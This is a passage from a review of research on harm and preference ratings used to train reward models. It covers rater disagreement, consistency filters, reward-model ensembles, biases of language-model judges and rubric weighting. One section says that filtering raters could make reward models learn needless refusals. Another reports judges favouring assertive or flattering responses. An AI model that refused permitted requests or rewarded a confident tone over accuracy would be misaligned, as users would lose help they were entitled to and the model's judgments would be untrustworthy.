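Here p is the share of raters who said yes and q is the model's predicted probability of a yes. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so the model learns to predict 0.48 for the divided response. A majority label replaces p with 0, so training pushes q towards 0.

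Soft labels improved accuracy on the inference questions from 51.8 to 55.3 percent and made no clear difference on the other datasets. They also brought predictions closer to the raters' answers, by 13 percent for inference, 16 percent for politeness and 32 percent for pictures (the paper reports an average of 32 percent, but these figures average 20). The models' predictions were more uncertain on items that people disagreed about.

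The results were less encouraging for hate speech. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used posts that three raters had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on about half of the posts. In 42.6 percent of the disagreements in the test set, they were divided only between "hateful" and "offensive".

One BERT model was trained on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters. All three were at least 80 percent accurate on posts where raters had agreed and 55 to 58 percent accurate where they hadn't. The test always counted the majority label as correct, even when a single vote decided it in a two-to-one split, so no method could have done very well on the disputed posts. The models differed in how confident they were when they were wrong about posts that had divided raters between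 "hateful" and "offensive". Their confidence was 71 percent with majority labels, 65 percent with soft labels and 50 percent with separate outputs. A safety team could send low-confidence posts to a person for review.

Raters had also highlighted the words that led to their decisions. Among pairs of raters who labeled such posts differently, 58 percent had more than half of their highlighted words in common. These raters seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds, although Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out noise with only three raters per post. They recommend replacing the categories with a graded scale.

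A graded scale helps only if the developer keeps the grades. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate borderline prompts on a four-point harm scale, then reduced the ratings to "harmful" or "safe" because agreement was strongest at the two ends. A safety classifier trained on the combined human labels was better than one trained on the dataset's original labels, but the combined labels no longer recorded how harmful each prompt was.

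*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) assigns items to five safety levels based on agreement among three language-model judges. An item gets the safest or the least safe level only if the judges are unanimous. The three levels in between indicate that the judges disagreed, not that the item is moderately harmful.

Raters rarely split as sharply as in the example. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people who disagreed about a response's harmfulness usually differed by one step on the scale, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and extreme disagreements were very rare. The mean is a fair summary when ratings are that close.

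### A dataset full of middle cases

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected full distributions of ratings for requests chosen to be difficult. They had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150 of these versions. Almost two-thirds came from the middle three of the eleven levels. One hundred Americans then rated how harmful a helpful and accurate answer to each request would be, from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 asked how to traffic children across borders. Raters used their own values to score everything else.

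People disagreed most about requests written to be of intermediate to high harm (levels 0.4 to 0.8). One of the most divisive asked which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because the average rating limits how far ratings can spread. If a request's average rating is 5, the standard deviation can't exceed 22 points, whereas at an average of 50 it can reach 50. Even so, a fine scale with shared examples clearly didn't make people agree about requests in the middle of the range.

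Li and colleagues tested whether safety models could predict each person's ratings of 50 requests. They gave some models the ratings of the other 100 requests as examples. The table shows the average error, converted to the 100-point scale.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, a public safety classifier, answering yes or no | 40.3 |
| Random guessing | 38.6 |
| WildGuard's probability that the request is harmful | 36.4 |
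| GPT-4.1 without examples | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with average ratings as examples | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the person's own ratings as examples | 19.6 |

WildGuard did worse than random guessing partly because its yes-or-no answers are scored as 100 or 0, and both are 50 points away from a rating of 50. With so many cases in the middle, the test penalises any model that gives only extreme answers, even if its threshold between yes and no is sensible.

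Average ratings barely helped GPT-4.1, while a person's own ratings reduced its error by about a quarter. On the divided response, for example, any single prediction for all 100 raters will be wrong by at least 28.8 points on average, but a model that has seen a person's other ratings may be able to predict whether that person will give it 80 or 20. Some of the gain probably came from learning how each person uses the scale, since PEBS improved predictions on the same dataset by correcting for that alone.

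Personalisation suits a user who wants to avoid upsetting content. It is less suitable when the harm falls on somebody else, because a person who wants help with a fraudulent email would presumably set a lenient limit on fraud.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Li and colleagues treat disagreement as information about people's values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reply that developers should first check whether the answers express values. They start from a 1964 study in which Philip Converse asked people the same political questions at different times and found that their answers were often only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

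Similar behaviour appears in PRISM, where some raters scored the same chatbot response more than once. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain all three scores. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and later a 54. This person may have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second, building a preference from whichever thought came to mind. A third gave a 47 and then a 1 to a response that merely repeated the user's question, and had probably not read it properly the first time.

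Raters can also read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both have real preferences and may answer consistently, but the average of their scores measures neither quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues want to test validity before combining answers, mainly because each problem needs its own remedy. A developer should leave out answers that reflect no preference, rewrite questions that people read differently, and treat preferences built on the spot with caution. Only stable disagreements need methods that represent several points of view. A noise model with a separate parameter for each rater would treat all of these as the same kind of error.

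They propose four tests:

| Test | What a rater judges | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same item in a later session | No settled preference |
| Rewording | The same request in different words | A preference built from the wording |
| Order | The same two responses in reverse order | Shortcuts or careless answers |
| Related items | Several items that involve one value | No coherent position on that value |

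Repeating ratings can be cheap. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. None of the four tests detects a rater who consistently reads the question in an unintended way. Detecting that takes interviews, or statistical checks on whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

The evidence from PRISM shows that these problems exist but not how common they are. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to having no preference, 14 to preferences built on the spot, 4 to mistakes with the task and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These labels depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about, which is why they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges in the no-preference group.

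PluriHarms didn't have anyone rate the same request twice, so it compared each person's ratings of seven pairs of similar requests. It counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 240 of 673 cases (36 percent). But PluriHarms had judged only three of the seven pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, one request was worse, such as a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. Its own later analysis showed that in 106 of the 240 cases, the person had correctly rated the worse request more than 15 points higher.

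The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and in those, 17 percent of the cases differed by more than 30 points. Some of those differences may still be reasonable. One pair was about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. The goal in the first version was to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and in the second it was to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings were 80 and 65, perhaps because the first sounds like sabotage and the second like reckless management.

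### Which raters a consistency filter removes

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of the requests in PluriHarms and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

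Low inconsistency means that a rater scores requests on the same theme more alike than requests in general. However, Li and colleagues designed the dataset so that requests within a theme differ in severity. Suppose Eva gives five requests about animal cruelty scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and Finn gives them 80, 85, 85, 90 and 90. The variances are 800 and 14. If random sets of five scores have an average variance of 1,000 for both raters, Eva's inconsistency is 0.8 and Finn's is 0.014. Eva may have noticed that some requests were worse than others, but a filter could remove her and keep Finn, who scored all five as very harmful.

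This may explain why the remaining raters were stricter. The half with lower inconsistency gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. But someone who scores everything on a harmful theme highly will tend to have both a high average and a low variance within themes, so the measure alone could produce much of this relationship.

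The 13.2 points are also the difference between the two halves, not the effect of removing one. With halves of equal size, the overall average lies midway between them, so dropping the less consistent half raises that average by about 6.6 points.

For the majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per request and used a cut-off of 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11 percent. Removing the more consistent half changed it for 11 requests. The 18.6 percent appears to be the sum of these, 28 out of 150. With only five raters per request, dividing the raters at random would also have changed some labels near the cut-off, but the researchers don't report how many.

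A modest imbalance in which raters are kept can change a borderline response's label. If the more consistent half contains 30 of the people who gave the divided response an 80 and 20 of those who gave it a 20, its mean rises from 48.8 to 56 and its label becomes "harmful". Training a reward model on the filtered ratings would lead to more refusals. Whether those refusals would be needless depends on whether the people removed were careless or saw distinctions the others missed, which this measure can't determine. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

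### Keeping the disagreement

People who think that disagreement reflects real differences in values want the reward model to represent it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small group of them, called an ensemble. Each reward model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of raters who prefer it:

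calibration error = average of (share of reward models − share of raters)²

If 52 percent of raters prefer response A to response B, a single reward model that always prefers A has an error of (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23. Two reward models with opposite preferences, weighted 0.52 and 0.48 to match the raters, have a combined error of zero. The developer can train a separate language model with each reward model and show users a range of answers, let them choose a point of view, or pick a language model at random according to the weights.

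Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed in an ensemble depends on the error the developer will accept, not on the number of raters. Halving the acceptable error roughly doubles the number of models. They train the first model on the raters' vote shares, then train each new one on the error that remains. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had lower error than the best possible single model.

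The single model in that comparison always picks the majority's choice. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 52 to 48 split by scoring the two responses 0.08 units apart. In an ensemble, each reward model can score one response clearly above the other, so an 80 to 20 split doesn't have to become a middling score.

But those opinions may not belong to any actual rater. Suppose half of the raters object to advice on doses and half object to advice on picking locks. The same half could object to both, or each rater could object to only one. The vote shares are the same either way, and Halpern and colleagues say that nobody can recover the true groups from them. Their method also assumes that every rater has a preference. If half of the votes on a pair were guesses, the ensemble would still reproduce them as if they were preferences.

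An ensemble trained on comparisons also has no cutoff between acceptable and harmful responses, which is a problem for safety. Under the theory, a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the raters as a whole, with a limited loss of calibration. That would keep out extreme views, but it could also remove the view of a few pharmacists who recognised a dangerous combination of drugs. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral reply or a refusal is often safer on highly sensitive questions, and they don't offer the method as a general answer to contested ones.

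### Asking the same person twice

The full distribution of ratings for the divided response is the same whether the raters belong to two settled camps or each of them is undecided and has a 48 percent chance of saying 80. Asking them again would distinguish the two cases, because settled raters would all repeat their answers, while undecided raters would do so only 0.48² + 0.52² ≈ 50 percent of the time. If 80 percent of raters repeated their answers, a simple estimate would be that 60 percent had settled views and the rest were guessing.

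*Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of research on language data, found that studies rarely report how well raters agree with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but the correlations between different people's ratings were below 0.5 for both similarity of meaning and overall similarity. Those raters disagreed with each other even though their own opinions were fairly settled. Similarity is a less emotional subject than harm, so the same may not be true of judgments about harm.

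In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how consistently individual raters judged toxic comments, then compared a model's predictions with each rater's stable opinion. The model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.95 to 0.73. If the disagreement had been mostly noise, removing the noise would have left raters largely in agreement, and the score should have stayed high. This is some of the better evidence that people draw the line on toxicity in different places.

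Repeated items also give a developer a fairer way to find careless raters than checking who disagrees with the majority. For this reason, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues estimate raters' quality from how consistent they are with themselves. A rater who gives an item 80 every time it appears would pass this check, even if most people give it 20.

People who change their answer when asked again may still have a consistent opinion. Someone whose rating of a response varies between 45 and 55 out of 100 will often switch between "harmful" and "not harmful", even though they consistently consider the response borderline. Repeating a 0 to 100 rating would reveal this, but repeating a yes-or-no question would not. People may also repeat an answer because they remember it, or change their minds for a good reason after reading more responses.

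Repeating a question can't show why a rater's answer stays the same. A rater who overlooks a drug interaction will probably overlook it again, and a rater who thinks the question is about harm to the user will keep ignoring harm to others. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, raters instead reviewed their disagreements. They had initially given identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted answers compatible with their own, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment that the raters recognised as valid.

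Developers can also look for signs of indecision while raters work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of responses and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice. A safety team could ask those raters for a reason, or show the response to more people, before deciding how to classify it.

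## Whether language-model raters show the same effects

To use a language model as a rater, a developer writes a prompt that contains the user's request, one or two responses, and a question such as "How harmful is this, from 1 to 7?" or "Which response is better?" A program then extracts the number or choice from the reply. Each item usually gets a fresh prompt, so a run of mild responses can't shift the next score, as it can with people. But the format still matters. When Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the results of their training experiments, the winner depended on whether it rated responses or compared them.

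Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The developer can therefore see how likely each score was, which isn't possible with human raters.

### Scores that bunch together

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on three sets of political texts. People had already compared pairs of these texts for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign adverts or grandstanding in congressional hearings. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the human choices and used its scores as the reference.

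When language models scored the texts from 1 to 9, they used only a few of the numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the adverts a 1 or an 8. People bunch their ratings too, but a language model may do so partly because some numbers are more common in its training text. In one large text collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent".

A weighted average can separate texts that would otherwise get the same number:

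score = sum of ( each number × its probability ) / sum of the probabilities

Suppose a model gives one advert an 8 with 60 percent probability, a 7 with 30 percent and a 5 with 10 percent. The advert's probability-weighted score is 7.4. A second advert, given an 8 with 60 percent probability and a 9 with 40 percent, scores 8.4. Without the weighting, both would get an 8, the most likely rating. The method needs a model that spreads its probability across several ratings. Llama-3.3-70B put nearly all of the probability on one rating, so its scores stayed bunched together.

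Comparisons gave better measurements than unweighted scores, but weighted scores ordered the texts at least as well as comparisons did. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-72B, with five examples in the prompt.

| Texts | Rank correlation, weighted scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Error, weighted scores | Error, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
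| Negative adverts | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Comparisons still had smaller errors on two of the three sets, but that test favours them because the reference scores also came from a Bradley-Terry model. The result on order differs from what Licht and colleagues report for people, who are more accurate when they compare.

A language model can order items well and still misjudge the distances between them. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B ordered the adverts nearly as well as Qwen-2.5-72B (0.89 against 0.91), but its error was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13). Such errors would matter in a method like that of *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which has GPT-4o score harmfulness from 0 to 1 and uses the scores as training weights.

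### Turning comparisons back into scores

Some developers switch to comparisons when direct scores are too close together to distinguish items. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model label documents by quality before training other models on them. The direct scores fell within a narrow range in small, carefully selected datasets, so the researchers put each document through seven comparisons and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. They then sorted the results by hand into five levels from low to high, because comparisons show only relative quality and can't establish where "high" begins.

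Zhao and colleagues, whose specialists had ordered Chinese paintings more consistently by comparison, developed a training method called PSDistill on the same principle. It trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to score paintings, using the model's own judgments of about 3,000 unlabelled paintings:

1. The model compares every pair among 50 of the paintings, and Elo turns the 1,225 results into scores.
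2. The model compares each remaining painting with ten of those 50, which places it on the same Elo scale.
3. A formula converts the Elo scores to a scale from 1 to 5.
4. Training rewards the model for scoring paintings in the same order as these labels. Pairs with similar labels count for less.

This takes about 31,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 4.5 million. The table shows how well the model's scores matched the specialists' order, averaged over three categories of painting.

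| Training labels | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.504 |
| The model's direct scores | 0.557 |
| Majority votes from its comparisons | 0.628 |
| Comparisons mapped to a 1 to 5 scale | 0.709 |

The format made a difference even before training. The original model's comparisons, combined by Elo, had a correlation of 0.638 with the reference, while its direct scores had a correlation of 0.504. But each direct score was a single answer, and weighting the possible scores by their probabilities might have narrowed the gap. Another limitation is that the reference was based largely on human comparisons. PSDistill's correlation with the specialists' average ratings was only 0.621, though this was still higher than for the versions trained on direct scores and majority votes.

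Zhao and colleagues call the converted scores calibrated, but no human rating anchors them. The formula is

score = 1 + 4 × σ( 6 × (q − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 3 )

where q is a painting's Elo score. The worst painting in the set always gets 1.2 and the best gets 4.8, however good or bad they are. If a developer applied the formula to 3,000 harmless responses, it would place at least one of them near the "most harmful" end, just as a forced ranking would.

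The scale helped mainly by showing which paintings were close in quality. When Zhao and colleagues stopped giving close pairs less weight, the correlation fell from 0.709 to 0.660, losing more than half of its lead over majority votes.

### Confident wording

Comparisons can also magnify a language model's biases. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, wrote 400 requests with three formatting rules each, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs", so that a program could check each response. They then took responses that followed every rule and made a more assertive, wordier or more flattering version of each. They asked four open models to judge only how well each response followed the rules, so the correct answer was always a tie.

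Llama-3.3-70B called 3.2 percent of the pairs a tie when it compared the two responses, but gave both the same score 93.2 percent of the time. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 7.3 and 88.0 percent. The researchers had shown each pair in both orders and combined the results, so position alone doesn't explain the difference.

Equal scores aren't necessarily a sign of good judgment, since a model that gave every decent response a 7 would also produce them. Tripathi and colleagues therefore made the assertive response break one, two or all three rules. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the response broke only one or two rules, while direct scores still identified the better response. On open-ended conversations, they rewrote the losing response in each pair. The preferred response changed in about 35 percent of comparisons and 9 percent of pairs of direct scores. No program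 could check those answers, so some of the rewrites may have been real improvements.

A rater could choose response C, the worst of the paracetamol answers, over a safer response because it sounds more certain. A reward model trained on such choices would then learn to reward a confident tone.

### The order of the responses and the scores

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare pairs of summaries of 200 newspaper articles, with each pair shown in both orders. At first, the longer summary won 74 percent of the time. After the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57 percent of the time, although the lengths then differed by only about one word on average.

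Position still had a large effect. When the models had to choose, reversing the order changed the winner in 24 percent of pairs for the most consistent model and 53 percent for the least consistent. Most models favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary 76 percent of the time. That is a bias of about 1.1 by the formula used earlier for people, compared with at most 0.13 for the raters in HelpSteer2-Preference.

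Allowing ties did not solve this by itself. In six of eight tests, the models' answers became less consistent between the two orders, partly because they called a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other. The researchers also had the models judge four qualities, such as coherence, one at a time. In that format, allowing ties and requiring a written analysis before each judgment cut inconsistency by 44 to 65 percent compared with doing neither. These two changes also made the models more consistent than under the original forced choice in seven of the eight tests, but in the other, GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency rose from 28 to 36 percent. With both changes, the models chose the same winner in both orders for only 9 to 29 percent of judgments and called a tie both times for 51 to 67 percent, so a developer who discards ties would have little left to train on.

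Repeating the question also helps identify close pairs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the answers went against the majority. The models' average scores for the two responses typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10, so a single comparison could turn a trivial difference into a clear win. A majority vote needed 11 repetitions to match the result of all 50 with 95 percent probability. Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses each time, so position bias probably caused some of the changes in the models' answers.

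Direct scores can depend on position too, because the model has to pick from a list of scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled the descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5 so that each appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased model would choose each place 20 percent of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Reordering the scores changed which response ranked highest for 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. If the list always runs from 1 to 5, the bias tends to push all responses towards the same end, and a developer can partly allow for this when setting a threshold. For the models that benefited from averaging over random orders, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

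### Tests on graded harm

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the broadest recent test of harm scores. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Fifteen people rated the toxicity of each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7. The models scored the same sentences on four scales, with three versions of the instructions, and the researchers converted every score to the 1 to 7 scale.

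Averaged over all the sentences, the models' scores were typically within 0.16 points of people's. They were less accurate on individual sentences, with an average error above half a point in 83 percent of the tests. Changing the scale alone moved a model's average by up to 0.93 points. Most of this variation came from the scale from −3 to 3, probably because the models treated 0 as "neutral". Since 0 is the middle of that scale, a harmless sentence scored 0 becomes a 4 after conversion. Scores on the other three scales differed by only 0.07 points on average.

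Individual models also tended to be strict or lenient in their ratings, and this tendency carried over from toxicity to a separate test on positive and negative sentiment. It resembles a human rater's offset. Averaging three different models' scores reduced the deviation from human toxicity ratings by 35 percent.

These results are encouraging for mild and moderate toxicity, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff left out the most toxic sentences to protect their raters. Toxic language is also easier to recognise than dangerous advice, and response C could be polite.

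Other checks on severity scores are less demanding. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used a language model to score harm in counselling conversations from 1 to 5, but tested only whether a score of 2 or more matched people's judgment that a response was harmful. Cohen's kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39. Because the test treated all scores from 2 to 5 alike, it did not check whether the model could tell mild harm from severe harm.

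*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared language-model harm scores with the average of five people's ratings on a seven-point scale and classed the agreement as strong. Its prompts included human-rated examples retrieved for each reply. Good examples can make use of the scale more consistent, but if the examples differ between replies, the reference points do too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models agreed with one another much more on violence and extremism than on operational misuse.

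### Written criteria and their weights

Rubrics replace one broad judgment with several narrow ones. For the paracetamol request, a rubric might include questions about whether the response advises more than the safe dose, whether it mentions the interval between doses, and whether it is easy to understand. A language model answers each question, and a program combines the answers.

Writing a separate rubric for each request can make the line between safe and unsafe responses much clearer. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote rubrics for 3,489 requests. Each rubric lists the harms a response might cause, along with exceptions such as general explanations or legal information. On 236 responses, a language model agreed with people's safety labels 95.3 percent of the time with these rubrics, compared with 87.3 percent with only general instructions.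 Two other models improved by 5 and 9 percentage points.

A response counts as unsafe if it meets any one of the harm criteria, so the label doesn't show how severe the harm is. Counting the criteria met wouldn't solve this, because a response that met only a criterion about lethal instructions could be worse than one that met three about tone. The count happened to rise with the danger in one rubric about inhaling gas from cream canisters, where some responses only made the experience sound pleasant and others also explained how to produce the gas.

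Even a rubric with several levels may not measure how severe a harm is. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) grades responses to harmful requests from 1 for a refusal to 5 for complete help. A requested slur and working malware both get a 5, and incomplete malware could get a 3. Because the grades measure how fully the response complied, a reward model trained on them would learn to treat the slur as worse than the incomplete malware.

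If the developer wants a single number, the criteria need weights. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use

rubric score = sum of ( weight × answer ) / sum of the weights

where "yes" counts as 1, "part" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 3 to answering directly, 2 to being easy to read, and some other weight to staying within the safe dose. Response A is safe but gets "part" for directness and readability. Response C is dangerous but gets "yes" for both.

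| Weight on the safe dose | Score of A | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

With a weight of 2, the dangerous response scores highest. Raising the weight from 5 to 20 leaves the order unchanged but increases the gap from 0.25 to 0.70, which gives the language model a much stronger incentive to avoid responses like C. The rater's answers are the same in every row, so the rubric's author alone determines the size of the gap, much as Meta set the margins in *Llama 2*. In this method the author is GPT-5, which writes the criteria and weights before anyone has seen a response.

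Weng and colleagues add an overall score from a language model and, where possible, automatic checks of requirements such as length. These additions raised one model's accuracy on the safety items of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, from 90.5 to 92.2 percent. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained on comparisons scored 96.7 percent. Accuracy on such a test can't show whether 5 or 20 is the better weight, since both put A above C.

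A developer could avoid the trade-off by giving zero to any response that fails a safety criterion. C's readability could then never offset its unsafe advice, but the reward model could not distinguish C from the response that recommends taking the tablets with whisky. To separate them, the rubric would need further criteria for permanent injury and death, and someone would have to decide how much each should count.
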